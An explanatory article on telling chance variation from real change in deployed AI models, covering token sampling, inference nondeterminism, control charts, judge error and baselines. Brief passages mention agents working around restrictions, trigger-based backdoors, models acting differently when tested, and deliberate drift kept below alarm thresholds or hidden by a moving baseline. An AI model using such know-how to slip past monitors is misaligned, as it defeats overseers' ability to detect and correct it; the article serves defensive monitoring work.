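# Telling random variation from real change in the behaviour of deployed AI models

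## Random variation and real change in a model's outputs

A large language model generates text partly by chance, so it will usually answer the same question differently if asked twice. Any measure of a deployed model's behaviour will therefore vary from day to day. For example, a model that receives 1,000 requests a day and refuses 2% of them will refuse 20 a day on average, but a day with 14 or 26 refusals is normal and isn't evidence that the model has changed.

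Sometimes, though, the model's behaviour has changed. The provider may have swapped in a new version without announcing it, or a faulty server may be garbling some of the replies. Monitoring means telling such changes from chance while the system runs. Most of its tools come from factory quality control, where engineers have faced a similar problem since the 1920s.

### How a model draws its next token

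Language models read and write tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function then turns the scores zᵢ into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has only four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125, so the top token has probability 12.182 / 19.125, or 0.637. The same scores give different probabilities at other temperatures.

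| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

To pick a token, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal these probabilities, draws a pseudo-random number and takes the token whose segment contains it. At temperature 1, the agent would deny about 19 of 1,000 identical requests, give or take a few. If the operator doubled the temperature, denials would roughly quadruple even though the model itself was unchanged.

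The model adds each randomly chosen token to the text before scoring its vocabulary again, so a different choice early on can change everything after it. In a chat, this may only change the wording. An agent, a system that lets the model call tools and act on the results, can end up sending one customer's case to a human but not an identical one.

Some providers also return the logarithm of each token's probability, called its logprob. In the toy case at temperature 1, the top token has a logprob of −0.45 and the least likely token has one of −3.95. Logprobs give the distribution itself, while a reply is only one draw from it, so a team that monitors logprobs would seem not to need to account for chance.

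### Why outputs still vary at temperature zero

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the highest-scoring token approaches one. At a setting of exactly zero, software picks that token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Since nothing is drawn at random, the same prompt should give the same reply.

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which Horace He and colleagues gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City",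 and further differences followed.

The root cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but one that subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1 returns 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular idea that, in ordinary use of a language model, outputs also vary because graphics processors (GPUs) run many calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. A simple test supports the lab's view, since the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on one GPU, gives results identical to the last bit.

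A model's output can vary with the other requests the server is handling. The server groups many users' requests into batches, and the size of the batch affects how the numerical routines split up their sums. When traffic rises, the batch grows, which changes the order of addition and the last digits of the logits. With routines that fix the order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were the same. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a run that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 with an improved version of the routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the same approach was added to SGLang, a widely used serving program. An operator can therefore remove this source of variation by accepting slower runs, but a customer who uses the model through an interface cannot.

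Hardware can also change a model's outputs. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, it was zero. The 9-point figure is extreme because the competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. But the mechanism is general. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a rounding error can change which one ranks first, and this can happen at any of the thousands of steps in a long chain of reasoning. In one pair of runs, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in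 the first, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in the second.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities behind such swaps. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside varying other requests, on three kinds of NVIDIA GPU and one Huawei accelerator. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed, and the pattern was much the same on all four machines. This pattern follows from softmax. With two candidate tokens, a small shift in the gap between their logits changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times that shift. A shift of 0.1 therefore changes a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001. Fu and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because they used models small enough to run on a single GPU.

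When the logit of a very unlikely token shifts, its logprob changes by nearly the same amount, even if its probability barely changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025 and plotted the returned logprobs. Every one varied around a steady average. A team that raises an alarm whenever today's logprobs differ from yesterday's will therefore raise one almost every time.

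### Common causes and special causes

Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, studied this problem in manufacturing. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), he asks the reader to write the letter "a" repeatedly and try to make every copy alike. Nobody can, because the paper is uneven, the pencil wears, and the hand is never quite steady. Yet one person's letters vary within a range that distinguishes them from another person's. Shewhart's definition of control therefore allows for variation. A phenomenon is under control when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future.

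The statistician W. Edwards Deming supplied the terms now in use. Common-cause variation is the routine variation that a stable system produces, which for a language model comes from sampling, hardware and the ordinary mix of requests. Special-cause variation has a specific, findable cause outside that routine, such as a new version of the model. *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) presents the distinction mainly as a way to show who can act. One of its charts covers 20 factory workers whose defect rates all scatter around 2%, no more widely than chance would produce. Blaming the worker with the worst week would achieve nothing, because the 2% comes from the materials, machines and procedures that all 20 share, and only management can change those.

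A process can be under statistical control and still perform badly. A model that gives dangerous medical advice in 2% of its replies every week is stable, but it still needs fixing. Alarms that detect change won't flag the problem, because the rate stays the same. Fixing it requires retraining the model or redesigning the product around it.

Deming warned of two mistakes, which Lean Blog's *Two Kinds of Mistakes* (2025) revisits. One is to treat common-cause variation as if it had a special cause. This leads to what Deming called tampering, which does harm. Suppose a team wants refusals at exactly 2% and edits the model's instructions every evening to cancel that day's deviation. If the deviations are pure chance, the edit carries today's error, with its sign reversed, into tomorrow's figure. Tomorrow's figure then contains two independent errors instead of one, so its variance doubles and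 its standard deviation grows by about 41%.

The opposite mistake, as the health-care improvement institute IHI describes it, is to ignore a special cause on the assumption that it is normal variation. A monitoring team makes this mistake when it sees a model's refusal rate for dangerous requests fall from 98% to 95%, attributes the drop to random variation, and learns a month later that the provider had replaced the model.

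Whether a cause counts as common or special depends on where the team draws the boundary of its system. For example, the operator of a model can see every request in a batch, so it can treat other users' requests as an input. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server as a whole is deterministic, because it returns the same set of replies whenever it receives the same set of requests. A single customer sees any effect of those other requests as noise because the rest of the batch is hidden from them.

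A shift in who uses the model can also count as either random variation or real change. Suppose a model refuses 1% of requests from ordinary users and 11% of those from security researchers, who ask about malware more often. If researchers send a tenth of the requests, the overall refusal rate is 2%. If their share doubles, the rate rises to 3%, even though the model treats each request as before. A company whose traffic shifts like this several times a year will have those shifts in its baseline, the record of normal behaviour against which it judges new data, and can treat them as routine. For a hospital whose only users are its own doctors, a sudden influx of people asking about malware is a special cause that needs urgent attention. A team that only wants to know whether the model itself has changed can send it the same test prompts, or probes, every day, so that changes in who uses the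 model don't affect the results.

### The changes that monitoring has to find

Five kinds of special cause matter most for deployed models, and they leave different traces over time.

- A silent update is a change to the served model or its surrounding software that users are not told about, and it usually appears as a step, with one level before a certain hour and another level after it.
- A fault in serving, such as a misconfigured machine, also tends to begin with a step, but it may affect only the requests that reach that machine and it ends when engineers repair it.
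- Emerging misbehaviour, for instance an agent that begins to work around its restrictions, often comes as isolated events with long quiet stretches between them.
- A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present, so the change stays confined to those inputs.
- Deliberate gradual change is a drift, in which someone keeps each day's movement small enough to pass for noise.

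Steps are the easiest to find, and some evidence suggests they are common. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. Two replied that they could not share details, and one of these added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers also could not tell from the logprobs whether a provider had altered the model or only the machines running it.

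### False alarms and detection delay

Any rule that can catch a real change will sometimes raise a false alarm. Suppose a team sends a model one probe an hour and treats each reply as a coin toss, counting it as heads if it is longer than the baseline median. While the model stays the same, heads come up half the time. The team decides to raise an alarm after five heads in a row.

An unchanged model will eventually produce five heads in a row by chance, which is a false alarm. The average number of flips until this happens is called the average run length, or ARL0. If Eₖ is the expected number of flips to reach k heads in a row and p is the chance of heads, then Eₖ = (Eₖ₋₁ + 1) / p, starting from E₀ = 0. With p = 0.5, this gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and, for five heads, 62. At one probe an hour, the team would get a false alarm about every two and a half days on average. The first can come much sooner,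 since the first five flips are all heads one time in 32.

Suppose an update makes the model wordier, so that 75% of its replies exceed the old median. The detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm. With p = 0.75, the same formula gives an average delay of about 13 hours if no run of heads was under way when the change came. Requiring a longer run makes false alarms rarer, but real changes then take longer to detect.

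| Heads in a row before an alarm | ARL0, unchanged model (hours) | Average delay, 75% heads (hours) | Average delay, 60% heads (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 13 | 30 |
| 8 | 510 | 36 | 146 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 67 | 411 |

With ten heads in a row as the threshold, the team has a false alarm only every 85 days, but it takes almost three days to notice the large change and 17 days to notice the small one. For a given rule and a given stream of data, a threshold that lengthens the time between false alarms also lengthens the delay in detecting a change. A team can shorten the delay for the same rate of false alarms by probing more often, measuring something more informative than length, or using a better rule. Counting heads in a row discards evidence because a single tail resets the count. A CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, keeps more of that evidence. Each of these improvements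 still leaves a tradeoff between false alarms and delay.

A single statistical test, of the kind used to compare two groups in an experiment, does not work as a monitor. At the usual 5% level, it gives a false positive one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If it is run every hour on new data, it raises a false alarm every 20 hours on average (an ARL0 of 20 hours).

### Deployment as a problem of process control

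The coin example assumes that the flips are independent and that the team knows the exact chance of heads, but neither assumption holds for live traffic. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that trustworthy deployment is still a problem of statistical process control, Shewhart's field, provided the methods are adapted to the peculiarities of language models. Xie wants operators to ask whether the system's behaviour has changed, in addition to the usual question of whether a given answer is good, because good results before release do not guarantee good results afterwards. User populations, the documents a system retrieves and the policies that govern its refusals all change, and attackers find new approaches.

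Xie's scheme treats each whole interaction as one observation, made up of the prompt, the response and any feedback. Each interaction may depend on everything before it, since users adapt to earlier answers and agents act on their own earlier output. The operator scores each interaction for some property, such as calibration or safety, and computes a statistic from all the scores so far. An alarm sounds the first time the statistic crosses a threshold, which the operator has set to limit false alarms during normal running. The operator might then carry out an audit, fall back to another system or suspend one feature. Any guarantee of accuracy based on the old behaviour may also have to be suspended until someone re-establishes it.

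This is a position paper without experiments, and its case rests on how well the method fits the problem. The method fits silent updates well, but Shewhart's condition that past experience must allow prediction is harder to meet. A factory can usually run a machine for a month to learn how it normally behaves, whereas a deployed agent that learns from its users may never stay stable for that long, and Xie concedes that fixed baselines may be inadequate there. The scheme also depends heavily on the score. Xie does not propose a universal one, and a change that does not affect the chosen score will raise no alarm, however much it matters to users.

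## Choosing what to measure and estimating its normal variation

### Turning conversations into a number

The score for a conversation can be a yes or no, such as whether the model refused, or a quantity, such as reply length. The monitoring team then combines the scores into one figure for each hour or day.

Small choices in how a metric is defined can make it change even when the model hasn't. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of breaking a policy, and the team counts conversations with at least one violation. The rate is about 0.5% for conversations of five replies and about 1% for conversations of ten, so it doubles if users go from five replies to ten. Unclear replies also need a rule. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses probes to look for shifts in a model's safety-related tendencies, counting hedged answers as failures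 and separately recording how often the model ran out of tokens before answering. A team that dropped hedged or unfinished replies could see its rates move whenever such replies became more common.

Some measures need a judge, which is a model or classifier that scores another model's outputs. Others come straight from the logs.

| Measure | What it picks up | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Changes in safety training or filters | Extra refusals of innocent requests that offset fewer refusals of dangerous ones |
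| Judged violation rate | Breaches of a written policy | Harms that the policy or the judge overlooks |
| Tool errors | Broken tools and malformed calls | Calls that run correctly but do the wrong thing |
| Reply length | Many updates to the model or its instructions | Changes of content at the same length |
| Embedding distance | Broad shifts in topic or style | Rare events, and small edits that reverse the meaning |
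| User complaints | Failures that users notice | Flattery and other harms that users like |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. An embedding's distance from the baseline average can reflect almost any change, though often only weakly. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between breadth and sensitivity. A narrow measure responds quickly to the change it was designed for but may miss others. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, fine-tuning a model on harmful medical advice left its average score across seven safety dimensions unchanged, while its score for declining extra resources and power fell by about 18 points. On new questions that drop was 12 points, still large enough to matter. A team therefore needs a narrow measure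 for each harm it fears most and a broad one for unexpected changes, though each added measure brings more false alarms.

### Fixed probes and live traffic

Probes remove the effect of changing users and also let the team choose informative prompts. A small logit shift changes a refusal probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), while the sampling noise is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). Borderline prompts, with refusal rates near 50%, are therefore noisier but still better at revealing such a shift. With 1,000 replies, a logit shift of 0.2 moves a 50% refusal rate by 3.2 standard errors but a 95% rate by only 1.4.

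The drawback of probes is that they may not resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, OpenAI tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release by replaying earlier user conversations with the new model. For behaviours whose rate in production went on to change by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately challenging prompts predicted it 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Forecasting a new release is a different task from daily monitoring, but the result suggests that rates on hard test prompts may not change in the same direction as rates in ordinary use. OpenAI still regards purpose-built tests as better for severe behaviours that seldom occur in traffic.

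Probes also have to use the same settings as the product. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical data in which three-quarters of the answers were harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its replies were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct answers. With reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer on self-interest 30 points less often. A team whose probes always allow reasoning could miss such a change in a product that turns reasoning off to save money. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Answers to the most test-like probes in this study changed at least as much as answers to the others, but that does not rule the problem out.

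Live traffic avoids these problems because it shows the behaviour that matters, but its rates change with its users. Replaying a fixed sample of real conversations every day is a useful compromise. The input stays constant and is realistic at first, but it becomes less representative as people find new uses for the model. Public collections of conversations are a weaker substitute. OpenAI cautions that one of them, WildChat, may lack sensitive uses because people volunteered their conversations. Replay is hardest for agents, whose behaviour depends on files and other systems that the team would have to reconstruct.

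Most teams will want both kinds of data. If violations rise in live traffic but not in the probes, the users may have changed, or the model may have changed in a way the probes do not cover.

### The components of variance

When n independent conversations each have the same chance p of a flag, the standard error of the observed rate, meaning its typical distance from p, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

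Repeated probes break the independence assumption. Suppose a team sends 50 probes 20 times each every day, and the model refuses 20% of the 1,000 requests. The formula gives a standard error of 1.26 percentage points. But the model may nearly always refuse some of the probes and never refuse others, so 20 replies to one probe carry less information than replies to 20 different probes. If k is the number of replies per probe and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between probes, the standard error becomes

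SE = √(p(1 − p) / n × (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With ρ = 0.5, this is 4.1 points. It measures how well the 50 probes represent all the prompts the team might have chosen. When the team compares one day with another, it uses the same 50 probes, so the differences between them cancel. Only the sampling variation within probes is left, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) / n), or 0.89 points. The simple formula therefore understates the error in generalising to other prompts and overstates the error in comparing days.

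*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the same two components and shows how the design of a comparison affects the smallest difference it can detect. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 percentage points for a standard test to detect the difference, if each model answers each problem once and the analysis compares only their averages. Comparing them problem by problem, with many answers to each, reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. A monitoring team can make the same comparison between yesterday's model and today's.

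A fuller account adds the day and the judge. With P prompts, R replies to each and J judge readings of each reply, the variance of a day's average is roughly

σ²(day) + σ²(prompt) / P + σ²(reply) / PR + σ²(judge) / PRJ

If the prompts stay the same, the second term is a constant offset and cancels in comparisons between days. The day term covers anything that affects all of a day's replies together, such as the hardware in use, and sampling more replies that day will not shrink it.

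Repetition at each level separates the components:

- Scoring the same reply several times gives the judge's variance.
- Sending the same prompt several times within an hour gives the variance of replies plus that of the judge, which the team can subtract.
- The variance between the prompts' averages, less the part that the limited number of replies explains, gives the prompt component.
- Repeating the whole exercise on many days gives the day component.

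In the example, sampling within probes alone would give the daily refusal rate a standard deviation of 0.89 points. If the team observes a standard deviation of 1.5 points over a month, the day component is √(1.5² − 0.89²), or about 1.2 points.

Kaplan recommends starting with a null test, which samples the same model twice and checks that the difference is zero within its error. Across 40 set-ups, the 95% interval for self-interest wrongly excluded zero twice, as expected by chance. The standard error also determines the smallest change that the probes can reliably detect. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 points when the model nearly always gave the desired answer, and 6.5 to 11 points when it did so less often. The calculation treats the sample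 as 30 questions, not 180, because wordings of the same question are not independent. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

The size of each component depends heavily on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), models suggested new uses for plastic bottles, and sampling within a model accounted for 11% to 34% of the variance. Agents tend to vary more from run to run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in agents' scores to differences between runs of the same configuration. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which draws on 60,000 attempts at software tasks, the success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run the researchers picked. A team can't use these figures for its own product, but they suggest that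 a team monitoring an agent with one run per task will often mistake noise for change.

### Noise and errors in the judge

Judges add variation even when their versions are fixed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical material at temperature zero. Verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed on an identical rerun, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because most of the flips cancelled out. Judge noise therefore has a limited effect on a daily rate, but a list of newly failing conversations is unreliable until the team has rerun the judge. In the study by Kaplan, the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, and more questions would have improved precision far more than a better judge.

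Consistent errors are harder to remove than random ones. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took majority votes from repeated runs of the same judge in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Going from one vote to five raised one small judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it kept making the same mistakes.

These errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. If θ is the true violation rate, the judge flags a share

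p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

where sensitivity is the share of real violations it catches and specificity is the share of acceptable conversations it passes. Take a true rate of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The judge flags 1.45% of conversations, and more than two-thirds of those flags are wrong. If the true rate doubles to 1%, the flagged rate rises only to 1.89%. If an update to the judge lowers its specificity to 98%, the flagged rate jumps to 2.44% with no change in the monitored model at all.

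*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the equation for θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This recovers the 0.5% in the example, provided the team knows the judge's error rates from human-labelled cases. At such low rates the team needs to know the specificity precisely, since an error of half a percentage point would be about as large as the violation rate. The correction is often unnecessary for detecting change. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, the flagged rate rises and falls with the true rate, though by a smaller proportion.

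The choice of judge is a larger source of error in studies that compare models. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between three judges made up 43.8% of the variance in an average safety rating, while the wording of the prompt made up less than 0.5%. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, scores differed two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge. A monitor that always uses the same judge avoids most of this error, because the judge's constant offset cancels when scores from different days are compared. Changing the judge changes the offset, so the scores shift even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

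*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured such steps by scoring the same research proposals with successive versions of three judges. The new Qwen version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed between proposals. A team can recalibrate after a simple shift like the Qwen one, but would have to reject the Mistral judge because its scores no longer distinguish good work from bad. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on a reference set are enough to tell these cases apart before a switch.

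Judges accessed through an interface can change without notice, so the check has to continue afterwards. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled conversations at regular intervals. Because the conversations and labels never change, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. If the judge stays the same but traffic moves into areas where it performs badly, a team needs fresh labels to detect the problem. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system in which people relabel about 300 items a week. The team retunes the judge if the judge's agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below that of the average human rater.

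Using several judges reduces the dependence on any one of them. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns judges to items in rotation, which cancels the average differences between judges for the same cost as using a single judge. With five judges, an update that shifts one of them by half a point moves the average by only a tenth of a point, but the team then has to monitor all five for changes.

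### When the underlying rate varies from day to day

Even with a perfect judge, the formula for the standard error of a rate can badly understate normal variation in live traffic. Suppose a product handles 2,000 conversations a day and the average flag rate is 0.5%. Sampling alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.005 × 0.995 / 2,000), or 0.158 percentage points. A control chart plots a measure against limits that routine variation should rarely cross, usually set three standard deviations from the average. Here the upper limit would be 0.97%.

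Now suppose the true rate also varies between days, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, because the mix of requests changes. The total standard deviation is √(0.158² + 0.2²), or 0.255 points. The upper limit is only 1.86 of these total standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed value exceeds that limit about 3% of the time. The team gets a false upper alarm about once a month, instead of the expected one every two years.

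More data makes this worse. With 200,000 conversations a day, the sampling standard deviation falls to 0.016 points and the upper limit to 0.55%, but the true rate still varies by 0.2 points. The measured rate will exceed the upper limit on about four days in ten and fall below the lower limit on about four more.

Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning more variation between periods than independent sampling alone would give. *Overdispersion in health care performance data* (Mohammed and Laney, 2006) discusses the same problem in hospital statistics, where very large samples make the limits so tight that far too many results appear to have a special cause.

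The remedy is to set the limits from the variation the team actually observes. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, sets out a version called the p-prime chart, which also allows for days of different sizes:

1. For each day i, calculate the sampling standard deviation sᵢ = √(p̄(1 − p̄) / nᵢ), where p̄ is the average rate and nᵢ is the day's number of conversations.
2. Express the day's rate as a standardised score, zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄) / sᵢ.
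3. Take the absolute difference between each score and the one before, average these differences and divide by 1.128. The result, s(z), estimates the standard deviation of the scores.
4. Set the limits at p̄ ± 3 × sᵢ × s(z).

The divisor 1.128 is the average absolute difference between two independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If sampling explains all the variation, s(z) is about 1 and the limits are the ordinary ones. In the example, s(z) is about 1.6 at 2,000 conversations a day and 12.7 at 200,000.

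| Conversations a day | Upper limit from sampling alone | Days above it by chance | Upper limit from observed variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.97% | 3% | 1.26% |
| 200,000 | 0.55% | 41% | 1.10% |

A hundred times more traffic brings the corrected limit only slightly closer to the average, because most of the remaining variation is between days. To detect smaller changes, the team has to explain some of that variation. The correction treats all the variation between days as routine, including any part with a cause the team could find and fix.

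### Weekly cycles, correlated days and mixed groups

Some variation between days is predictable. If a product serves offices during the week and students at weekends, every Saturday may look like a change. The team can compare each day with the average for the same day of the week, which also keeps the weekly pattern from widening the limits.

Probe results may also follow cycles. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score showed no long-term trend, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of its variance. They suggest that providers may economise when their servers are busy, but this is unconfirmed. The evidence is weak because it comes from one problem and one model. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025),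 GPT-4.1's results were fairly stable over five days, although that is too short to reveal a weekly cycle. Sending probes at varied hours throughout the week takes little effort and guards against possible cycles.

Neighbouring days can also resemble each other after the team has removed the weekly pattern. For example, a news story may affect users' questions for several days. This is autocorrelation, and it makes Laney's day-to-day differences too small. If the correlation between successive days is r, the method's estimate of the standard deviation is √(1 − r) times the true value. With r = 0.5, limits meant to be at three standard deviations are at 2.1, and a false alarm comes about once a month instead of once a year. The team can chart the errors of a forecast based on the previous day's value, or widen the limits to match the longer-run variation.

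Combining unlike groups can hide a change that affects only one of them. If a change affects only a fraction f of the traffic, a chart of that group alone shows it 1/√f times more clearly than a chart of all traffic, as long as sampling is the main source of noise. For a group with 5% of the traffic, that is 4.5 times. In simulations by Li, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, while separate monitors for each topic did. Good groups contain conversations that ought to behave alike, such as those in one language or from one product feature. Splitting the traffic too finely leaves few conversations in each group, and every extra chart adds false alarms.

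### Building the baseline

A short baseline gives unreliable limits. The estimated standard deviation is typically wrong by about 13% with 30 independent days and by about 24% with ten. If the estimate is too low by that much, limits that should give a false alarm every 370 days give one every 110 days with the 30-day baseline and every 45 days with the ten-day baseline. Correlation between days reduces precision further. At r = 0.5, 30 days give an estimate of the average no more precise than ten independent days would.

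Zhou and colleagues found that their method could keep false alarms under control with as few as 30 observations from normal operation. But their theory requires those observations to be independent draws from normal behaviour, and 30 conversations from one Tuesday contain no information about weekends. A baseline should therefore cover whole weeks. Four weeks include only four Sundays, so eight weeks are better if the product stays the same for that long.

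A longer baseline is more likely to contain a fault. If the provider changed the model halfway through and moved the measure by three standard deviations, the ordinary standard deviation of the whole period would be 80% too high, and the next change of that size could fall within the limits. An estimate from day-to-day differences would be only about 4% too high in a 40-day baseline, because only one difference spans the step. The textbook chapter *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* describes how some software also discards unusually large differences. A wide gap between the two estimates is a reason to look for a step, a trend or autocorrelation before using the baseline.

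No statistical check will reveal a fault that was present throughout the baseline, because the data contain no period without the fault to compare against. To find such a fault, a team can have people read a sample of the conversations, or run the same probes on an earlier version of the model if one is still available.

The team must also decide whether the baseline should move. A fixed baseline catches slow change but goes out of date as users and products evolve. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) argues that fixed baselines are useless for groups of interacting agents, which drift naturally as they work. A moving baseline adapts to such drift but can also hide it. Suppose the flag rate in the 2,000-conversation example rises by 0.01 points a day and the team compares each day with the average of the previous 28. That average lags by 14.5 days,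 so the underlying gap stays at 0.145 points, far inside the limit of 0.76, however long the rise continues. With a fixed baseline, the average rate would cross the limit after about 11 weeks. Someone could also exploit a moving baseline to change the model's behaviour unnoticed.

A fixed baseline suits probes well because their inputs don't change, so any lasting change in the results needs an explanation. Live traffic usually needs both a moving baseline to detect sudden changes and a fixed one from a period the team has checked. After a confirmed update, the team can start a new baseline but should keep the old fixed one, because several updates that each looked acceptable can add up to a large change.

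## Setting up a control chart

A control chart needs a centre line, an estimate of routine variation and a rule for raising an alarm. The three common types differ mainly in how much past data the rule uses. A Shewhart chart applies the rule to each day's figure separately. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart averages today's figure with earlier ones, giving older figures less weight. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of small deviations and resets it to zero whenever it would go negative.

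The earlier product with 2,000 conversations a day and a normal flag rate of 0.5% can serve as the example for all three charts. The team expects 10 flags a day and wants to know how soon each chart would detect a rise to 0.65%, or 13 flags. We assume for now that the conversations are independent, the team knows the baseline exactly and the judge never changes.

### The Shewhart chart

The team builds the chart in four steps:

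1. Take the average rate p̄ from the baseline, here 0.005, and multiply it by the number of conversations n to get the centre line of 10 flags.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of a day's count, √(np̄(1 − p̄)), which is 3.15 flags.
3. Draw limits three standard deviations either side of the centre, at 19.5 and 0.5.
4. Plot each day's count and raise an alarm if it falls outside the limits, which means at 20 flags or more, or at none.

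When flags are this rare, the Poisson distribution describes their count well. Its variance equals its mean, so Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) sets the limits for a count at the mean plus or minus three times the square root of the mean. That puts the upper limit at 19.5 again. If traffic varies, the team has to convert counts to rates before comparing days, as Quality Digest explains. The limits then become p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n). On a Sunday with only 500 conversations, the upper limit rises from the usual 0.97% to 1.45%.

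With a mean of 10 flags a day, the Poisson chance of 20 or more in a day is 0.345%. The average time to a false alarm (ARL0) is the reciprocal of that, about 290 days. The chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is 10%, and half of all first false alarms come within about 200 days.

If the mean rises to 13, the daily chance of reaching 20 flags goes up to 4.3%, and the average detection delay is 1/0.043, or about 23 days. In that time the product would produce about 70 more flagged conversations than usual. The chart is slow because it tests each day's count separately. Ten days in a row with 15 or 16 flags would be very strong evidence of a change, but they would not trigger an alarm because each day's count is well below the limit.

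### Three sigma as a convention

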